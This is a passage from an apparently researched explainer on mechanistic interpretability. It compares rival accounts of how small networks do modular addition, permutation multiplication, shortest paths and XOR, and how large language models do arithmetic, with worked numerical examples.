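The network can do this with absolute values. Two ordinary neurons can together compute an absolute value, one handling positive totals and the other negative totals. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70), and its direction gives half the angle of the answer, up to a half-turn. The network doubles this angle using the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*. The first coordinate becomes 0.56 − 0.70 = −0.14. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.79 for the second. The point (−0.14, 0.79) lies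 at an angle of 100 degrees. The number 2 is at 103 degrees and its neighbours are 51 degrees away on either side, so the answer is again 2.

The two procedures give the same answers but not the same scores. In the pizza, the score for each candidate has an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is large if the two numbers are close together on the circle and small if they are nearly opposite. All the following sums equal 2 modulo 7:

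| Sum (frequency 1) | 1 + 1 | 4 + 5 | 0 + 2 | 3 + 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock's score for the right answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pizza's score for the right answer | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference by calculating how much the score for the right answer varies among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, as a fraction of its overall variation. A value near 0 suggests the pizza algorithm, because it means that *a* − *b* largely determines the score. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

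A second test compares how the scores respond to a small shift in each of the two points. In a product, the effect of changing one number depends on the other, so a clock should respond differently to the two shifts. A pizza only adds the points, so its responses should match. On a scale where 100% means identical responses, the network with fixed attention measured 99% and the one with ordinary attention 33%.

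Removing some of the networks' circles gave results consistent with both tests. If two numbers are exactly opposite, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which belongs to every slice. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 therefore have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network only one circle, it got 33% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the procedure predicts. With three circles, the pizza network got 91% of the sums right and the clock network got them all right. The researchers had to damage the networks because both are almost perfect when intact and make too few errors to distinguish the procedures.

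Neither procedure covers all networks of this kind. Zhong and colleagues trained many more transformers, and the numbers lay on clean circles in only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the team left the procedures of those networks for later work.

### An approximate Chinese remainder procedure

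In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so the number is 10.

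The theorem works because 91 is 7 times 13. It cannot split up a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, but a network can use waves to narrow down the answer in a similar way. In the table of scores for 5 + 4, the first frequency gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and the second to 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such groups approximate cosets. An exact coset would be a group such as all numbers with the same remainder. Each neuron is active when the answer is in a particular group, and the output combines this information from all the neurons.

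They also worked out how many frequencies such a network needs. For *m* frequencies chosen at random and a modulus of *n*, the right answer leads every other by more than δ*m*, with a probability of at least ρ, if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

With *n* = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. Nanda and colleagues' network used five, which is close to this estimate. A modulus ten times as large needs eight.

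To check the account, the team trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, then replaced the neurons with fitted waves. Across a wide range of training settings, the replacement did not reduce accuracy. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

This account covers more networks than the clock or the pizza because it doesn't specify how a network combines the two inputs, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. Someone who knows only that a network uses approximate cosets therefore cannot predict whether its score for 3 + 6 will be lower than its score for 1 + 1. The clock or pizza description is more useful to an examiner who wants to know where a damaged network will fail.

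### Two accounts of networks that multiply permutations

Addition modulo *p* is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Multiplication modulo *p* is another if *p* is prime and 0 is left out. Networks can also learn modular multiplication, but earlier analyses found waves of every frequency in them, which suggested a less readable procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the analyses' use of a Fourier transform suited to addition.

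Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The numbers 4 and 5 are the fourth and fifth powers, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents 4 and 5 modulo 6, which gives 3. The third power is 6, which is also the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. When the numbers are reordered by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and they show that the network multiplies by adding exponents.

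A harder case is the group of permutations of five objects. It consists of the 120 ways to rearrange them, and multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. The network receives two permutations and has to output the result. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out that the test consists of new pairs of permutations the network has seen in training, so it can succeed only by learning the rule.

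Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use representations in the group-theory sense, meaning square tables of numbers (matrices) that stand for the elements of a group. The network turns both permutations into matrices and multiplies them. For each candidate answer, it then multiplies the product by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This total is largest for the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, so the clock is a special case.

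They had considerable evidence. Two representations accounted for 85% of the variation in the network's scores. Keeping only this part reduced the loss on the test pairs by 70%, and ablating the rest did not affect it. They also reported finding the matrices themselves in the network's weights and activations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task but concluded instead that the neurons sorted permutations into cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from a trivial case with single numbers.

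One of their examples is a neuron that checks whether the combined permutation makes this move. The permutation carried out first takes the object from place 5 to some place *x*. The second takes the object from some place *y* to place 1. The combination moves the object from 5 to 1 only if *x* and *y* are the same. The neuron adds a number for *x* and a number for *y*:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
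|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added for *x* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number added for *y* | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when the places match. If *x* is 4 and *y* is 2, the sum is 4 and the neuron is active, so the object does not end up in place 1. But if *x* is 2 and *y* is 4, the sum is −4, which the neuron replaces with zero, just as if the places had matched. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active in these cases. If both neurons are inactive, the object moves from place 5 to place 1. Repeating this test for all 25 pairs of places determines the whole permutation.

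Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. When they reversed the signs of both contributions, accuracy stayed at 100%, since sums of zero remain zero. Reversing only one sign reduced accuracy to zero. They also replaced the neurons' usual function with the absolute value, so that −4 became 4 and a single neuron could distinguish a match from a mismatch. Accuracy remained at 100%, and average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. The coset account predicts this improvement, which the representation account doesn't explain.

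They also showed why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. If a network scores candidates by how many cosets they share with the right answer, those scores correlate with the totals from the matrices, so the 85% figure fits both accounts. The ablation results also fit both, because removing the parts that carry a representation also removes the parts that carry the cosets.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both the coset account and the one before it left much of the networks' internal structure unexplained, and offers a more complete account that unifies the two. It took three attempts to get this far, even though modular addition and permutations are among the best-understood objects in mathematics and researchers could run these networks on every input.

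### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

The 2024 paper checked its account with compact proofs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) had tried this method on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Such a proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. The simplest way to get this guarantee is to run the network on every input, but that soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. An explanation of how the network works lets one sort the inputs into a few groups and check only the worst case in each.

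Suppose a network adds modulo 7 by the pizza procedure with frequencies 1 and 2. The margin between the correct answer's score and the next-highest score then depends only on how far apart the two inputs are, counting the shorter way around the circle. The margin is 1.60 if the inputs are equal, 1.10 if they are one apart, 0.51 if they are two apart and 0.76 if they are three apart. These four cases cover all 49 input pairs.

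The real network will not follow the formula exactly, so the proof also needs a limit on the leftover, the part of each score that the explanation doesn't account for. This limit can be calculated from the weights. If the leftover can change any score by up to 0.3, it could lower the right answer's score by 0.3 and raise a rival's by 0.3, so the proof covers only pairs with a lead above 0.6.

| Largest possible leftover | Pairs with a guaranteed answer | Guaranteed accuracy |
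|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 49 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 35 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 21 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0% |

The network may be right about all 49 pairs in every row. A poor explanation gives a weak guarantee because whatever it misses counts as leftover, and the guarantee has to hold even if the leftover does as much damage as possible. An examiner who had overlooked frequency 2 would have to allow for changes of up to 1 in every score and so could guarantee nothing.

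Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs on networks from 151 different random starts. More faithful explanations of the networks gave higher guarantees, and shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and these allowances add up through the network even if the errors would mostly cancel in practice.

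The unified account gave guarantees for a large fraction of the permutation networks examined. Many of the rest turned out not to fit the account, so a failed proof can help identify networks that work differently. But a high guarantee does not rule out that another explanation would have given one too. Even a tiny network trained on the logical operation XOR has many explanations that pass the usual tests.

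### Bellman-Ford in a graph network

The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a textbook method from the 1950s, finds the shortest distance from a starting place to every other place on a map. It first gives the start a distance of 0 and every other place a very large distance, say 1,000. At each step, for every place, it adds each neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting road and keeps the smallest total.

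Suppose the direct route from the start is 4 miles to A and 1 mile to B, and A and B are 2 miles apart. After one step, the recorded distances are 4 for A and 1 for B. In the second step, A's distance changes to 3, because 1 + 2 is less than 0 + 4.

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) looked for this algorithm in a graph neural network, in which every place on the map updates its activations using its neighbours' activations. The network had two layers, one for each step of the algorithm. It was trained on a few maps with up to 6 places and tested on hundreds with up to 200.

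Their program, also called MINAR, runs the network on a map and on a corrupted copy with all road lengths set to zero. For each connection between neurons, it estimates how much the output would change if the connection's value were replaced with its value from the corrupted run, a technique called activation patching. The estimates take three passes through the network for each pair of maps, whereas exact patching takes a separate pass for every connection. The program then joins the connections with the highest estimates into complete paths from input to output.

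It selected 10 of the 18,240 connections. These 10 alone had an error of 0.055 on the test maps, slightly below the full network's 0.058. Removing them and keeping the rest raised the error to 21,871. The circuit therefore accounts for practically everything the network does on this task.

This result was expected, however, because earlier researchers had proved that a network with this design, trained in this way, has to learn Bellman-Ford, and had predicted the ten connections. The network's designers had also built in the step that keeps the smallest total. The experiment therefore supports the claim that MINAR can find a circuit more than the claim that training tends to produce textbook algorithms.

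The timing of the examination mattered here too. The full network did well on the test maps after about 1,000 passes, but the ten connections in the final circuit did not work on their own until about pass 3,000. Someone examining the network earlier would have found a larger circuit, which training later trimmed. The extra connections were a necessary part of the procedure at that stage, unlike the memorised answers in the addition network.

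He and colleagues also trained a network on seven graph tasks at once and applied MINAR to it. The network's test accuracy ranged from 36% to 98% across the tasks. They found that related tasks, such as three that depend on road lengths, used many of the same connections. But the result is a list of several hundred connections, which is not yet a rule that somebody else could apply.

In a smaller experiment with two tasks, they did find such a rule. The network had to give the shortest distances and also decide which places can be reached from the start within two steps. The textbook method for the second task, breadth-first search, marks the start, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, and ignores the lengths of the roads. The network got every test case right. Yet its circuit had only 11 connections and was almost identical to the one for Bellman-Ford, and the output for reachability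 was

$$-0.2927\times\text{distance}+2.6463$$

where "distance" is the network's internal value for the shortest distance. The output is positive if this value is below about 9. The network had learned the heuristic "if the distance is small enough, the place is reachable". It works on the test maps because places that the search has not reached keep a very large distance. On a map with long enough roads, it would presumably call a place unreachable even though a single road leads there from the start.

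## XOR: one small network with many explanations that pass the tests

Researchers needed three attempts to explain the permutation networks, and each attempt had evidence to support it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network has only one explanation. They used a network small enough for a computer to work through the candidate explanations.

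Its task was XOR ("exclusive or"), a logical operation on two inputs that are each 0 or 1, which makes four cases to learn. The answer is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output, and 18 connections. Keeping or deleting each connection gives 262,144 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all.

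### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by running each candidate with the rest of the network deleted, and kept the 85 that made no mistakes. They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. An activation can take many values, so each reading needs a threshold above which an activation counts as 1 and below which it counts as 0. A reading passed if each neuron's value always matched the output of a single gate applied to the values of the neurons before it. Each circuit had 536 passing readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

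They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a formula for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. They tried just two formulas on this network and found 159 ways to place them that passed a stricter test, which involves swapping activations between runs.

A second network, trained on the same task, had 59 working circuits and 114,230 readings.

### Two readings of the same neurons

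One of those 59 circuits has two neurons in its first layer, called P and Q here. Each neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when exactly one input is 1, and lowest when both are 1. The dividing line can therefore go in either of two places. For P, a line at about 0 separates the lowest activation from the others, which makes P a NAND gate ("the inputs are not both 1"). A line at 0.32 separates the highest from the others, which makes P a NOR gate ("neither input is 1"). Q can also be read as either gate.

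In the first reading, P is NAND and Q is NOR, and the output is 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0. In the second, P is NOR and Q is NAND, and the output is 1 if Q is 1 and P is 0.

| Inputs | Activation of P and Q | First reading: P, Q | Output | Second reading: P, Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | highest | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | middle | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | middle | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
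| 1, 1 | lowest | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both readings give the right answer in every row, and both passed, although they contradict each other about what P computes.

Activation patching could distinguish the two readings. The test would run the network on 0, 0 but give P the activation it has on 0, 1. In the first reading, P is 1 on both inputs, so the output should stay at 0. In the second, P changes from 1 to 0 while Q remains 1, so the output should become 1. At most one of these predictions can be right. The search for readings could not detect the conflict because it used activations from ordinary inputs, and no ordinary input gives P its middle activation while Q has its highest.

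### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns such swaps into a general test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this approach as the theoretical foundation for research on the mechanisms of neural networks. An examiner writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and chooses a mapping from each variable to the neurons that carry it. The examiner then runs the algorithm on one input, but replaces the value of one variable with its value from a run on another input. In the network, the examiner makes the same swap with the activations of the corresponding neurons. The score is the share of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

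Suppose the algorithm computes OR and AND, and answers 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. On inputs 1, 1, both variables are 1, so the answer is 0. If we replace AND with its value from a run on 0, 1, it becomes 0 and the answer changes to 1. If a neuron carries AND, replacing its activation with the one from 0, 1 must also change the network's output to 1. Four possible inputs make only 16 swaps per variable, so an examiner can try them all.

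Of the 56 formulas for XOR with up to three levels of AND, OR and NOT, only four passed this test, with a perfect mapping in the second network. The four are essentially one algorithm. Two are the same rule in different words, "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "it is not the case that both or neither are 1". The other two add a redundant check that at least one input is 1.

Its location was less clear. Together, the four formulas had 12 perfect mappings. All 12 assigned AND, or its opposite, to the same neuron, but OR could go to either of the other two neurons in that layer. Méloux and colleagues count mappings of the same formula to different neurons as incompatible explanations, so their totals overstate how many different algorithms fit a network.

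The totals also grow quickly with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the totals, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports often finding alternative circuits in pre-trained language models for low-confidence answers, and less often for high-confidence ones.

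### Mappings that supply the answer

In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train a mapping that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates, then convert the result back into activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that performs the task, provided a few conditions hold. The main ones are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activations that produce it.

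Roughly, such a mapping can identify the network's input from its activations and look up what the algorithm would compute for that input. After a swap, it can choose whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer. A perfect score then reflects what the mapping contains, so the examiner learns nothing about the network's own steps.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this on language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben were at the shop, and Ben gave the bag to", where the answer is "Ann". Their proposed algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. With a flexible enough mapping, it matched the models almost perfectly even before the models were trained, when their weights were random and they could not do the task.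 Such a network has no procedure for the task, so the procedure must have come from the mapping.

New sentences with the names used in the mapping's training data did not expose the problem, but the score was low when the test sentences used new names. An examiner can therefore catch some of these mappings by testing them on different kinds of input, or by training the same kind of mapping on an untrained copy of the network and checking whether it does as well.

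Philosophers have long debated a similar argument, that almost any physical system could count as running almost any program if we can interpret its states however we like. Some expected that requiring the system to respond correctly to interventions would defeat this argument. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the theorem as an even stronger argument of this kind.

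### Allowing only simple mappings

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. This helped in the experiment with names. The linear mappings' scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance and were nearly perfect only at the end of training.

But a linear mapping can also create a connection that the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer contains two numbers. The first, *g*, is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman, and nothing later in the network depends on it. The second, *s*, determines the verb, which is "is" when *s* is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man" gives *g* = −1 and *s* = −1, while "the woman" gives *g* = 1 and *s* = −1. Swapping *g* alone doesn't change the verb.

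The mapping could also use the coordinates *g* and *d* = *s* − *g*. For "the man", *d* is 0. The examiner replaces *g* with 1, the value for "the woman", and leaves *d* at 0. Converting back gives *s* = *g* + *d* = 1, so the network continues "the man" with "are". The link between gender and number exists only in the mapping, but the swap makes it look as if the network chooses plural verbs for women.

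Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, produced this false rule in a real language model, using mappings only slightly more flexible than the rotations standard in such work. They also examined a more plausible claim, that a language model adding two-digit numbers has a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the zero carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Their mapping made such changes reliably, but ablating the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that ordinary addition does not depend on those dimensions, though not conclusive, because networks sometimes compensate for missing parts. Researchers should therefore check a high score on swaps with an ablation.

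### Choosing the simplest explanation

One could also accept only the simplest explanation that passes the tests. Méloux and colleagues found that this did not narrow the choice to one explanation in their networks, and they question whether to reject an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

Training also does not reliably produce the simplest procedure. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 networks trained to read a sequence of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far is odd, which extends XOR to longer inputs. All 30 were always right. The smallest set of neurons that carried the answer had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Someone who assumed that every network used the two-neuron solution would have been wrong about 20 of them.

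### Accepting several explanations

Having several explanations may not be a problem if they are equally useful for predicting and controlling a network. For XOR, the two formulas that differ only in wording are equally useful because they predict the same result for every swap. The two neurons that can carry OR are also equally useful. Each passes every swap on its own, so someone can use either to change the output in the way the formula describes.

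It does not work for the two readings of P and Q, which predict different outputs for the same swap. The clock and pizza procedures for modular addition also predict different errors in a damaged network. Explanations can therefore coexist if they agree about interventions, including those that produce combinations of activations never seen in normal use. Nobody can try all of these interventions in a large network, so an examiner can only report that two explanations have agreed so far.

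### Comparing sets of implementations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them ask whether two networks work the same way without first describing how either works.

Nobody can list every implementation, so they generate variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit. Next they check whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second network. (Two sets of activations are close if a linear function converts one into the other with little error.) The comparison counts as 1 if its own variant is at least as close and 0 otherwise. They repeat this with the networks' roles reversed, and if *s* is the total after *n* rounds, the score is

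$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

If the networks work differently, each is closer to its own variant every time. Both comparisons in each round then count as 1, so *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0. If they work the same way, a network's own variant is closer only about half the time, so *s* is about *n* and the score is close to 1.

To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 transformers for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same procedure had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

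They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits to complete sentences with two names. The score averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two of the Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 models than expected, and the reason remains unclear.

An examiner could use the score to show that a small model is a fair substitute for a large one, which would save much work. But the score does not meet the naming test, because it gives no rule a person could apply. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to decide which parts they could safely alter. If two examiners disagree about the circuit, they may generate different variants and get different scores.

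### Two auditors, two reports

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often such disagreements might arise between competent auditors who use the same software on the same model. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections between its parts, and the task was again to complete sentences containing two names. Mahale identified seven choices an auditor has to make, such as how to ablate a part and how to score a circuit, and took the options for each from published work. The choice of ablation method can matter a great deal. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs led to completely different verdicts on the same neurons.

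Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, giving the layers that contribute most to the behaviour and how widely the behaviour is spread. Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it mainly in the late layers.

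Part of this disagreement is about size, because some settings select ten connections and others 10,000. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the statements still disagreed about the layers 27% of the time. These figures come from one model and one task, and one scoring method produced over half of the usable results, so the rates could be quite different in other systems.

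The circuits might still be different versions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures carry out the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But this doesn't seem to explain Mahale's result. In a typical pair of his circuits, both were right or both were wrong on 60% of examples, hardly more than expected by chance given their accuracy.

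Mahale suggests that a company should file a statement only if a large majority of defensible settings, say 80%, lead to it. This would stop an owner from trying settings until one gives a convenient answer. The statement could still be false, since all the settings could share a flaw.

When two auditors explain the same system differently, they can look for a swap for which their reports predict different outputs, and run it. For the readings of P and Q, running the network on input (0, 0) with P's activation taken from input (0, 1) would refute at least one report. For this to work, each report has to state exactly which activations count as which values. If both reports said only that P and Q "jointly compute XOR", the auditors would appear to agree and wouldn't know which swap to try.

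## Addition in large language models: many small rules

Two research teams have studied how GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, language models with publicly available weights, do arithmetic. One concluded that the models have no algorithm for it, only a large collection of rules of thumb. The other concluded that they add with a version of the clock, the procedure that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks trained on modular addition. The two descriptions are more compatible than the conclusions suggest.

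A language model takes a text and predicts the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a number. It gives every possible token a score and, in these experiments, outputs the one with the highest score.

### From a whole model to 200 neurons a layer

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied those two models and two from Meta, Llama3-8B (8 billion weights) and Llama3-70B (70 billion). They gave the models bare addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce "158" in one step and cannot work digit by digit. The results below are for Llama3-8B unless another model is named.

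A large transformer alternates attention layers with layers of neurons. Each attention layer contains several heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. To find out which parts matter, the team used activation patching. While the model worked on 226 − 68, they replaced one part's activation with the one it had on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the model moved from the first answer towards the second:

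$$E=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38)-P(38)}{P(38)}+\frac{P(158)-P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

Here $P$ is the probability of an answer before the replacement and $P^*$ is the probability afterwards. If the replacement raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6, the two fractions are 1 and 0.5, and the effect is 0.75.

Very few attention heads had a large effect. Six were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads were used in all four operations, and each copied the first number, the operator or the second number to the end of the problem. The layers of neurons then did most of the computation. A simple classifier could read the right answer from the activations at the last position, but only from about layer 16 of 32 onwards.

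When the team fixed everything outside this circuit at its average value, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. They measured performance as the right answer's score divided by the highest score. They tested only problems that the model gets right, so the figure is little evidence of how the model makes mistakes.

In each of the later layers, the 200 most influential neurons (about 1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the team analysed each operation separately, using 3,200 neurons from 16 layers.

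### What the rules look like

Each of these neurons is active on certain problems (its condition) and raises the scores of certain tokens (its action). It can therefore implement a heuristic in the sense used here. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. This rule applies to 226 − 68, which equals 158.

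Nikankin and colleagues looked at many such neurons and defined five types of rule:

- Range: a number lies between two limits, as in the example.
- Remainder: a number leaves a certain remainder, such as 0 when divided by 2.
- Pattern: a number has certain digits in certain places, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- Identical numbers: both numbers in the problem are the same. In subtraction, such neurons promote the answer 0.
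- Several results: the answer to a division is one of a small set, such as 4, 5 or 7.

The first three types can apply to either number in the problem or to the result. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often supply information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly.

No single rule has to identify the answer. Suppose only three rules apply to 226 − 68, and each adds one point to every number that fits it:

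| Candidate | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Has 5 in the tens place | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The right answer scores highest because it is the only candidate that fits all three. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, and by different amounts. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work together without any fixed order.

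A program labels the neurons automatically. For each rule, it counts the problems that satisfy the rule. If there are 500, it takes the 500 problems on which a neuron is most active (or, if the rule promotes answers directly, the 500 on which the neuron contributes most to the correct answer). The neuron gets the rule as a label if at least 60% of those problems satisfy it. The program found at least one label for 91% of the 3,200 neurons.

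A label is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. About one number in a hundred ends in 64, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with that pattern by only about 1%. But half of all numbers are even, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with the rule "the first number is even" by about 50%, not far below the threshold. The 91% figure combines strong matches with potentially weak ones. The team had no correct labels to compare with, so they chose the threshold by estimating false and missed matches by hand.

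### Switching the rules off

The labels helped predict the effect of ablation. In one experiment, the team switched off all the neurons with a given label and tested the model on 100 problems that satisfied the rule named by the label and 100 that did not. On the problems that satisfied the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and for most rules it fell less on the other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems because other rules supported the same answers. Some neurons also did not respond to every problem their rule covers.

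In a second experiment, the team took a single problem, listed the rules it satisfies, and ablated neurons labeled with those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. The labels therefore pass a form of the intervention test, since an examiner can use them to predict which neurons a given problem depends on.

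These experiments only switch neurons off, so they don't show how well a person with the full list of rules could reproduce the model's answers. That person would also need to know how strongly each neuron promotes each number. A harder test would replace the neurons with the written rules and check whether the model can still subtract.

With numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, although the researchers had suspected that too few rules applied to them. Together, however, these neurons promoted the right answer slightly less. This difference is too small to help much in predicting which problems the model will get wrong.

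They also examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of its training. The rules accumulated gradually. Those that survived to the end already accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' contribution in the earlier copies. They found no sign that the rules had replaced a different procedure, whereas the small addition network first memorised its answers.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first studied how a model represents a single number, then how it adds two. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, using prompts that included instructions. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

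They found that nine values describe most of what the models use about a number *a* when adding. One is *a* itself, which places the number on a line. The other eight are its coordinates on four circles:

$$h(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\right]^{\mathsf{T}}$$

The researchers fitted a matrix $C$ to each model to convert the nine values into activations. On the circle with period $T=10$, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 are at the same point because they have the same last digit. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the arrangement a generalised helix.

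To add two numbers, the model can add their positions on each circle, as a small clock network does. For 36 + 59, measured in fractions of a full turn, this gives:

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What this says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | it is odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | it ends in 5 |
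| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | it ends in 95 |

If the last circle were perfectly accurate, the model would hardly need the others. With some noise, it might show only that the sum's last two digits are close to 95, and the circle with period 10 would then determine the last digit. The line distinguishes 95 from 195.

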